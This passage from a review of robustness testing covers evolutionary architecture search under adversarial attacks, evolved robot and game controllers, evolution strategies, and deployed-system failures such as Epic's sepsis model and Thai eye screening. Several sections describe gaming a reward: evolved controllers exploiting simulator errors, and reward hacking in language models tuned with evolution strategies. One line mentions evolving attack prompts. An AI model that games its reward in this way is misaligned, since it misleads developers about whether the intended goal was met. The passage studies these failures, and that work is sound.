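| Adversarial | Clean accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | L∞, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial | L2, two attacks from AutoAttack | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The search improved what its fitness function measured. With ordinary training, the new network scores eight points higher under FGSM on images that the search never used. But almost all of that gain disappears under PGD, and Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be misleading to call the undefended network robust.

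The 8.69% under L2 attacks may not hold under Auto-PGD either. DENSER also seemed to resist L2 versions of PGD, but Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Valentim and colleagues did not report testing the undefended NERO-Net network with Auto-PGD.

With adversarial training, NSGA-Net is more robust than NERO-Net in L∞, the norm that NERO-Net selected for, but less robust in L2. These rankings also hold over all test images, where robust accuracy in L∞ is about 40.0% for NSGA-Net and 33.96% for NERO-Net, and in L2 about 51.6% and 59.7%. The 40% in the paper's abstract is NERO-Net's conditional figure.

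The L∞ result is particularly disappointing because the search started from the NSGA-Net layout. A hundred generations of selection for L∞ robustness produced a network that was eight times as large but less robust to L∞ attacks after adversarial training. Valentim and colleagues suggest that a network with 26.72 million weights needs longer training, and that the training recipe suits smaller networks better. Both explanations are plausible, but the team has not yet tested either. Mądry and colleagues used a similar recipe successfully on large networks, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

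The L2 advantage of about ten points is too large to be chance variation between the ten training runs, but it may be specific to this layout, since only one evolved network received the full test.

### ResNet-GA and small differences

Wang, Liao and Liu report a simpler search in *ResNet-GA* (2026), a two-page conference abstract. They keep the basic design of ResNet-32, a small hand-designed network, and use a genetic algorithm to choose the number of channels in each stage. Candidates train on a mixture of ordinary images and ready-made adversarial examples, and the algorithm selects those that do best under one chosen attack. They ran a separate search for each of three attacks, FGSM, SIA and Wieland, and another on the original data only.

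If the method works as intended, the network from the FGSM search should do best under FGSM, and likewise for the other attacks. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Data set and network | FGSM | SIA | Wieland |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-44, hand-designed | 20.8% | 62.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10: search on original data | 22.5% | 59.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10: search on FGSM data | 22.9% | 63.8% | 74.7% |
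| CIFAR-10: search on SIA data | 21.8% | 62.2% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10: search on Wieland data | 20.8% | 63.1% | 74.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet: ResNet-44, hand-designed | 29.6% | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet: search on original data | 30.9% | 22.1% | 23.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet: search on FGSM data | 28.4% | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet: search on SIA data | 30.6% | 22.1% | 23.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet: search on Wieland data | 30.9% | 21.6% | 22.2% |

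In six cases, the evolved network faced the same attack in testing as in its search. Of these, only the network from the FGSM search on CIFAR-10 had the best score outright. The network from the SIA search on Mini-ImageNet tied with the one evolved on original data, without adversarial examples. On Mini-ImageNet, the network from the FGSM search scored lowest of the four evolved networks under FGSM, 2.5 points below the one evolved on original data. It also scored below ResNet-44, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the evolved networks consistently outperform both hand-designed ones.

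Wang and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs. In the NERO-Net experiments, when the same undefended layout was retrained with different random seeds, its accuracy under FGSM had a standard deviation of more than one point. If ResNet-GA's networks vary as much, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The results therefore don't establish whether selecting on adversarial examples helped. The simplest way to find out would be to train each final layout several times.

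### Testing the winner with new images and stronger attacks

A high fitness score can come from real robustness, from luck with the images used for scoring, or from a weak attack. Selection favours all three, so the winner's score is likely to be too high.

Luck can inflate the winner's score. If 400 candidates all have a true conditional robust accuracy of 33%, and the search measures each on about 3,000 images, the standard error of each score is nearly 0.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about three standard errors too high on average, so the winner will appear to have an accuracy of about 35.5%. In practice, candidates share the same images and often have similar layouts, which makes the effect smaller. Testing the winner on new images removes this error, provided that nobody uses those images to choose between finalists.

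A search that uses FGSM favours any network on which FGSM fails, including networks with misleading gradients, and these networks will also pass an FGSM test on new images. NERO-Net scored 47.88% on images outside the search, but only 0.13% under 20-step PGD. Final validation therefore needs held-out data and attacks stronger than the one that guided the search, including at least one that does not depend on gradients. If developers change the search in response to those results, the final attacks become part of the search, and the next network selected needs a new test.

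The published searches meet this standard to very different degrees:

| Search | Robustness score during the search | Strongest tests of the final networks |
|---|---|---|
| Kotyan and Vargas | 2,812 ready-made examples | the same examples |
| Geraeinejad and colleagues | 9,791 ready-made examples | PGD with a small budget, Carlini and Wagner attack |
| Liu and Jin | one of five attacks, at random | PGD, 50 steps |
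| Liu and colleagues | FGSM and a predictor | PGD, 100 steps |
| Mousavi and colleagues | prediction of accuracy under 20-step PGD | PGD, 20 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | one of three attacks | the same three attacks |
| Valentim and colleagues | FGSM | AutoAttack |

Only one search's networks were tested with AutoAttack, and that search had the clearest negative result. The others may have found more robust layouts, or their tests may have been too weak to show that the layouts were no more robust.

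### Cost and adversarial training during the search

Most of the shortcuts in these searches exist because adversarial training is slow. Liu and Jin put the time for PGD-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at about 80 hours. At that rate, their 1,500 candidates would have taken 120,000 hours, or almost 14 years on one machine. They instead trained each candidate for 15 passes over 10,000 images, using one-step adversarial examples. Searches with ordinary training take less time but can still run for days. RoCo-NAS needed about 9.5 days on one graphics processor, and each NERO-Net run could take up to 200 hours to train its 400 candidates.

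One-step adversarial training is a risky shortcut. *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2020) describes a search that trains its networks only on one-step examples with a random start, to reduce computation. Liu and colleagues report that the search took less than a day on one processor, but the resulting networks scored only about 6% to 11% under PGD.

Valentim and colleagues also object that adversarial training during a search hides how much of the robustness comes from the layout. This is a good reason to leave it out of a scientific study of layouts. But a developer who wants a robust product will need to train the final network adversarially anyway, because none of the undefended networks discussed so far has withstood strong attacks at the usual budget. The NERO-Net results suggest that the best layout for ordinary training may not be the best one for adversarial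 training. For practical use, it therefore makes more sense to judge candidates after some adversarial training, or with weights from an adversarially trained supernet.

Including robustness in the fitness function has produced only small gains so far. Liu and colleagues' networks beat ResNet-18 by at most 1.2 points under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record by about three points, mainly by using larger networks and more data. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from better training than from searching for a new architecture.

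### Selecting for performance on shifted data

None of these seven searches included naturally shifted data in its fitness function. Adding it would be simple, such as by combining clean accuracy with average accuracy on images with added fog, blur or noise. Fifteen corruptions at five strengths would turn 3,500 validation images into 262,500. The network would only have to classify them, without computing gradients, so this would add roughly 4% to the computation needed to train a NERO-Net candidate. Developers could also try the idea without training any networks, because Jung and colleagues have already tested 6,466 layouts on corrupted images.

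Such a score would be most useful late in a search, when the leading candidates have similar clean accuracy. It would have the same weakness as a fitness function based on one attack, because the search could favour networks that are robust only to the chosen corruptions. A developer could check for this by keeping some types of corruption, and preferably some data from a new place or camera, out of the search and testing the winner on them.

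## Evolved controllers tested outside their training conditions

Developers also use evolution to produce controllers, programs that choose the actions of a robot or game character from its sensor readings or the image on a screen. A controller's action changes what it senses next, so small errors can build up, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. Pinville, Koos and colleagues, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that researchers score controllers in only one or a few environments, which does not guarantee good performance in others. They distinguish robustness, which is good performance in conditions close to those used for scoring, from broader generalisation to very different conditions.

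### Controllers that exploit a simulator's errors

Researchers usually evolve robot controllers in a simulator, but these controllers often work badly on the physical robot, a problem called the reality gap. No simulator is exact, so some gap is unavoidable, but evolution can widen it. If a simulator error makes a behaviour score better than it should, selection favours controllers with that behaviour, just as a search guided by a weak attack favours networks on which the attack fails.

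Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved small neural networks to control a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot. One network had to drive the robot to a lamp. Its behaviour in simulation was close to optimal and scored 7 out of 10. On the real robot, the same network made the Khepera jitter from side to side, approach the lamp very slowly and sometimes back into the rear wall. The researchers rated the match between simulated and real behaviour 2 out of 10, the lowest score among 30 networks.

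This network depended on noise that the real robot did not have. The simulated sensors and motors varied twice as much as the real ones. The network used one light sensor on each side to control the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and their readings were too weak to drive it forward. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings up at once and the robot advanced, but the real sensors were too steady for this to happen.

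Too little noise caused a different failure. One network, evolved in a simulator without noise, steered the simulated robot around its arena endlessly by turning it exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never responds exactly the same way twice, so its turns varied and it drifted off this path. It then ran into objects because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

Evolving controllers on the robot would avoid the gap between simulation and reality but takes much longer. Each run in this study used 1,000 fitness evaluations, each with two 20-second trials. On a robot, that is over 11 hours of driving per run, or about two weeks for all 30 runs. In simulation, a run took an hour or less. A compromise is to begin in simulation and finish on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which simulated controllers transferred badly to a Khepera, but a few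 more generations of evolution in the real world made them successful.

### Noise during fitness trials

The main purpose of the 1995 study was to find out how much noise a simulator should contain. The team measured the robot's sensors and motors, fitted the simulator to the data, and evolved networks with no noise, with the measured amount, and with twice the measured standard deviation. They made five runs at each level for each of two tasks, approaching a lamp and avoiding obstacles. For obstacle avoidance, the fitness in one trial was

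F = V(1 − √D),

where V is the sum of the wheel speeds and D is the size of the summed difference between the left and right wheel speeds, both suitably scaled. Driving fast raises F, while turning more to one side than the other lowers it. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
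| Avoiding obstacles | as measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Approaching a lamp | as measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

In both tasks, the match was about two points better with the measured amount of noise than with none. Neither task would be convincing alone, because the researchers judged the behaviour themselves and each row averages only five networks, but the agreement between the two makes the result more credible. The researchers had also suggested that extra noise might compensate for unknown faults in a simulator, but found only inconclusive support for this.

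The pattern of the noise matters as well as the amount. Simulators commonly add noise to each sensor independently, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that groups of real sensors can vary together. If a controller averages eight sensors with independent errors, the error in the average is 1/√8, or about 35%, of the error in one sensor. If all eight err together, averaging doesn't help, and the error is almost three times what it was in simulation. Meeden combined independent and shared noise in the simulator, and the evolved controllers transferred better.

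### Transfer to the robot as a second objective

Adding the right noise requires knowing roughly how the simulator differs from reality. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, instead made that difference part of the selection. They hypothesised that a controller's efficiency in simulation often conflicts with its ability to transfer to the robot. Their method uses Pareto selection with these as two objectives, as some searches for image classifiers do with clean and adversarial accuracy.

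Testing every candidate on the robot would take too long, so the method predicts how well most of them will transfer. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a function that takes a short description of a controller and returns a transferability score. In outline, the search works as follows:

1. Run a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot, and measure how much their behaviour differs.
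2. Fit a model that predicts this difference for other controllers.
3. Select candidates for high fitness in simulation and a small predicted difference.
4. Test some of the new candidates on the robot and update the model.

Koos and colleagues tried this on a navigation task with a small wheeled robot and a walking task with a four-legged one. In both cases, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied a similar method to the humanoid robot DARWIN-OP and combined predicted transfer with several measures of walking quality.

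Transferability is useful only alongside fitness. A robot that stands still behaves the same in simulation and reality, so it gets a perfect transfer score. A model fitted to about ten robot tests can also make wrong predictions about unusual controllers, so the developer still needs to test the final controller on the robot. Those tests cover only the conditions they are run in, so a controller that transfers well to a laboratory floor may still fail on carpet.

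### Evolved agents in altered games

Games make it easier to test a finished controller in many new conditions. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) evolved controllers that use only a small part of the screen. Each controller divides the image into 529 overlapping patches, rates the importance of each, and keeps the ten with the highest ratings. It passes only the positions of these patches to a small network that chooses the action. Colours and textures can therefore affect the action only by changing which patches the controller picks. The whole controller has 3,667 weights.

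The team trained it on CarRacing, a driving game with randomly generated tracks, which counts as solved at an average score above 900. They then tested it without retraining in three altered versions: one with random changes to the colours of the road and grass, one with black bars at the sides of the screen, and one with a red blob near the car. They also tested three other controllers for comparison: a "world model" that learns to compress and predict the screen, a network of 4.7 million weights evolved by a genetic algorithm, and a network trained with PPO, a gradient-based method. The table gives each controller's average score over 100 races, ± the standard deviation.

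| Controller | Original game | New colours | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Evolved attention | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

The attention controller kept at least about 95% of its score in every version. Evolution alone cannot explain this, because the network from the genetic algorithm lost almost half its score when the colours changed. The attention controller's restricted view of the screen is a more likely cause, although its size could also matter, since it is more than a thousand times smaller than that network. The comparison used one trained controller per method, so results might differ after retraining.

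The results were similar in DoomTakeCover, a game about dodging fireballs. The attention controller's average score was 1,125 in the original game and between 934 and 1,120 in versions with higher walls, a different floor or a block of text on the screen. The world model's average score fell from 959 to less than 250 in all three versions.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit this kind of controller. It failed under other changes. When they added a fake second lane beside the road, the car crossed over and drove on that instead. When they replaced the grass with random noise, the controller picked only patches of noise and averaged a score of −58. A controller of the same design trained from scratch with the noisy background averaged 577, so driving there was difficult but possible. In Pinville and colleagues' terms, the evolved controller was robust to several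 nearby changes but did not generalise broadly.

### Scoring by the mean, the worst case or the lowest tenth

An average score can hide rare failures. In the original CarRacing game, the PPO controller averaged six points more than the network from the genetic algorithm, but its scores varied twice as much. A developer who chose by average score would pick PPO, while one who wanted to avoid very bad races might prefer the evolved network.

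The fitness function has to make the same choice for every candidate. Tang and colleagues used the mean score over 16 races in CarRacing and five games in DoomTakeCover. Two alternatives are the worst score and the mean of the lowest tenth of scores, which financial analysts call expected shortfall. Suppose that three controllers each complete 20 trials, so that the lowest tenth consists of two trials:

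| Controller | Scores in 20 trials | Mean | Worst score | Mean of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 × 950, 2 × 100 | 865 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 18 × 750, 2 × 600 | 735 | 600 | 600 |
| C | 18 × 800, 1 × 760, 1 × 500 | 783 | 500 | 630 |

A ranks first by mean score, B by worst score, and C by the lowest tenth of scores. If a low score means only a short delay, A is the best choice. If a score of 100 means a wrecked robot, A would wreck a robot in one of every ten trials. B and C would wreck none, and C scores higher than B in all but its single worst trial.

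An unreliable controller can look perfect if it is tested in only a few trials. One that fails at random in 10% of trials has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of passing both of two trials, a 59% chance of passing all of five and a 19% chance of passing all of 16. Jakobi and colleagues averaged only two trials per evaluation, and noticed that evolution without noise tended to produce "hit or miss" strategies, which did extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. They suggested that more trials would give a better estimate but make each run longer.

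Using the worst score instead of the mean does not remove the need for more trials, because a failure that never occurs in testing affects neither. The worst score also depends on a single trial, so it is sensitive to luck. In DoomTakeCover, for example, a fireball from outside the visible area can hit even a good player. Giving all candidates in a generation the same starting conditions makes the comparison fairer, and changing those conditions for the next generation keeps evolution from adapting to them. The mean of the lowest tenth of scores is less sensitive to one unlucky trial, if that tenth contains several trials.

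A tester who searches deliberately for bad starting positions may also find a lower worst score than random trials do.

### Controllers with perturbed weights

Some researchers test robustness by changing a controller's weights instead of its surroundings. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, did this for an evolution strategy (ES). This method makes many copies of a parent network, adds random changes to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the parent's weights in the direction that the better copies indicate. If f is the score and θ the parent's weights, ES tries to maximise

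J(θ) = average of f(θ + σz),

where z is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. It therefore favours weights that still work well after random changes, even over weights that give the parent itself a better score.

Lehman and colleagues showed this on an artificial score surface, a hill with a small hole of zero score at its top. When the random changes were large, ES placed the parent in the hole, where it scored zero but most of its copies landed on the high ground around it.

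*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) is compatible with this, although its title suggests otherwise. It proves that, with enough copies, the ES update approaches one that uses the difference between each copy's score and the parent's. The random changes average out to zero, so subtracting the parent's score makes no difference in the long run. But the proof compares updates with the same σ, and finite differences measure the slope at the parent itself only when the changes are tiny.

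Lehman and colleagues then compared ES with a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a gradient-based method, on a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. Each method trained networks of about 167,000 weights to a reward of roughly 6,000. The team took ten networks from each method and made 1,000 randomly changed versions of each. A network's robustness score was the median reward of its changed versions divided by its original reward, so a score of 0.5 means a typical changed version earned half the original reward.

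The ES networks scored significantly higher than the others (p < 0.01), even when the networks from the genetic algorithm faced changes only about a ninth as large. The larger changes were the same size as those in ES training, so the test suited ES. The TRPO networks also scored significantly higher than those from the genetic algorithm, so evolution in general did not produce this robustness.

Robustness to changed weights does not imply robustness to changed inputs. For example, suppose two units each compute a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1. The first has 60 weights of +1 and 40 of −1, and the second has 20 weights of +1 and 80 of zero, so both output 20. Random weight changes with a standard deviation of 0.02 alter either output by about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so the two are equally robust in this test. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can lower the first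 output by 0.2 × 100 = 20, to zero, and the second by only 0.2 × 20 = 4, to 16.

Testing a controller by changing its weights also leaves its surroundings as they were in training. If a driving controller recognises the road by the green of the grass, small weight changes may do little harm on green tracks, but it could still fail where the grass is brown. Lehman and colleagues speculate that networks with robust weights may also cope better with other kinds of noise. Running the same walkers with noisy sensors or on a slippery floor would test this directly.

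### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to much larger networks, fine-tuning all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They report that it outperformed established reinforcement-learning methods in several respects, including "robustness across diverse base LLMs". This means that the method works with different starting models, not that the tuned models resist hostile prompts or cope with unfamiliar ones.

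Qiu and colleagues also found less reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reward hacking is closer to the reality gap, because the Khepera network that depended on simulated noise also scored well in an unintended way. But a model that pursues the intended goal in training can still fail on altered inputs.

The finding about robust weights may not carry over to these models either. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, report that during ES fine-tuning, every changed copy can score worse than the parent while the parent keeps improving. This can happen if, for example, moving a single weight by s changes the score by s − 10s². A copy at s = 1 then loses 9 points and a copy at s = −1 loses 11. ES moves the parent in the positive direction because that copy loses less, and a step of 0.05 gains 0.025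 points. In such cases, ES improves the model without making it robust to weight changes of the size used in training.

A developer could measure robustness to inputs by tuning the same language model with ES and with reinforcement learning until both versions reach the same score, then testing both with the same unfamiliar tasks and attack methods. The attacks should adapt to each version, as they should when testing image defences. Dong and colleagues describe methods that could generate such attacks, including evolving attackers against groups of changing policies and evolving attack prompts while reinforcement learning updates the defending model.

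## Failures observed in deployed systems

Field studies measure how a model performs with the people, equipment and attackers present in actual use. The best-documented failures come from medicine. Some were caused by patients unlike those in the training data and by poor photographs, but faulty labels, unsuitable alert thresholds and clinic routines were also major causes. Attackers try to evade phishing and spam filters, mostly with simple tricks rather than the gradient-based methods that researchers test.

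### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

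The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The table shows the result of sending an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Plain accuracy would have been a useless measure here because sepsis is rare. The model classified 79.6% of all stays correctly, but one that never sent an alert would have scored 93.4%. Doctors had already given antibiotics in time in all but 183 of the 843 cases that the model caught. A hospital would therefore have had to follow up about 38 stays with alerts to find one sepsis patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

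In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap between these results and Epic's. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians notice, at the time they notice them. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in official US statistics and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

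The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore does not measure how much performance the model lost by moving to a new hospital. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use.

A test on shifted data would have exposed the problem only if the testers had also changed the labels and the timing. Epic's figures already came from three sites, and results from a fourth site using the same definitions might have been just as good. An attack test would not have helped, because nobody was altering the inputs. An evolutionary search that used these labels in its fitness function would have favoured models that predict what doctors are about to do, no matter how many hospitals supplied the data.

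Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance could not explain 99.7% of the variation between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The meta-analysis also covers an Epic model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its average AUC was 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic had reported, so not all of Epic's models perform poorly in external validation.

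### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each health system, they chose the alert threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

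| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Visits with sepsis | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's new version did better than the old one at every site. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were correct. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, also held up. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted a prediction as early only if it came before a clinician's first sign of suspicion. The original had used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have inflated its results in Epic's tests. But Epic changed several things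 at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped. All four health systems had also adjusted the new model to local data, and it may do worse at a hospital that skips this step.

The right threshold differed greatly between sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital can discover such a difference before relying on a model by running it silently and comparing its scores with patient outcomes. This tests the model under distribution shift on the hospital's own patients and requires no new theory or attack software.

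A higher AUC did not always mean more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Repeated alerts add to the burden on staff. If every 15-minute score above the threshold counted as an alert, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one that precedes sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

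The table's last column shows a gap that the AUC does not reflect. Epic says that the model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases that the model caught there from 60% to 42%. Faster blood tests might fix this problem better than a more robust model.

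Testing a model already in use is also difficult because its alerts can influence the labels. The study defined suspected infection by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a doubtful case can become a recorded case that the model appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch to the new model, which makes a large effect less likely. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

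### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their retinal photographs. Google developed an image classifier that could read them in less than ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the classifier.

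The classifier had learned from high-quality photographs, and its designers had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of their images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections added delays because the system processed the images on remote computers. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

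Whether this counts as low accuracy depends on the denominator, as with the two versions of robust accuracy. If a model is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21% of all images, it gives a correct answer for only 0.79 × 0.95 = 75% of all images. A shift test with photographs from ordinary clinics would have revealed the problem before release if the testers had counted rejected images. If they had scored only the accepted ones, the model might have passed easily. No test on images would have revealed the slow connections or the cost of a second journey.

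The quality threshold probably also prevented some wrong diagnoses, so lowering it could have done harm. The fieldwork was designed to study clinic routines, not to estimate the model's error rate. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the error rate in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. The table compares the model's results for sight-threatening disease with those of the specialists who checked each image as a precaution.

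| | Accuracy | Diseased patients identified | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning model | 94.7% | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Retina specialists | 93.5% | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The model found more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did, with about the same share of false alarms. Google helped pay for this study, but the researchers judged the answers against a separate panel's diagnoses. They excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph, so the figures do not cover every kind of failure. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand. The model could therefore read photographs as well as a specialist while the screening service still failed many patients.

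### Radiology models at new hospitals

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that had tested models on images from outside the institution that developed them. Of the 86 algorithms in these studies, more than 80% did worse on the outside images and 24% had a substantial drop, defined as more than 10%, according to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

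At least 69 of the 86 algorithms scored lower after a change of hospital. If the change made no difference, about 43 would have scored lower by chance, and 69 is more than five standard errors above that. Some of the decline may instead be due to harder images, or to developers picking the version that scored best on their own data.

An earlier review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reports similar results. In 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on outside data. Individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%, and 17 of the 77 models lost more than 10%. The two reviews may share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 31% of the studies in the earlier review used outside data.

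More recent work shows both large losses and none. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested several models on images from a university hospital and a software company. All of them did worse than on the original data, and the AUC for predicting cancer fell by an average of 0.12. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* collects results for models that detect Parkinson's disease from different kinds of data:

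| Data | Change | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | another hospital | 96.4% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Brain waves | another university | 99.7% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
| Speech | other groups of speakers | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.78 |
| Handwriting | an unfamiliar language | about 82% balanced accuracy | about 38–65% balanced accuracy |

The large drops for speech and handwriting are plausible, because both differ between languages. The gains need more caution, because Yu and colleagues warn that a better score on outside data may mean that test data leaked into training or that the new patients were unrepresentative.

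Most of these are research models, and the reviews measure performance on stored data rather than harm to patients. Still, they show that a developer can find many failures before release by testing the model on images with reliable diagnoses from a second hospital. An average loss of 6% may be acceptable for some uses, but a hospital could still get the model with a loss of 44%.

### Attacks on phishing and spam filters

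Unlike hospital models, which mostly fail without an opponent, phishing and spam filters face people who profit from their mistakes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and industry practitioners, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that these attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

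A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, found no incident caused by adversarial examples of the kind researchers study or by any attack that used gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small part of the rest, they found evasion techniques that have been known for decades.

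A test on recently collected pages would probably have revealed the main weakness, since most of the difficult pages were new to the model. For the others, the most useful test would be an attack by people who know phishers' usual tricks. An L∞ attack on a screenshot might also find a real weakness, but it would not reproduce what these attackers did.

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A really successful attack would make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen that page. The data therefore show that simple tricks can confuse a modern detector, but they are poor evidence that nobody uses more advanced methods.

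Evading the model is only part of the attacker's task. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale activity, including the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layers, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer cannot easily tell which message or action triggered it. An attack that evades only the neural network may therefore fail against the full system. A phisher must also deceive the person who opens the page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, examines how users perceive pages designed to evade detectors.

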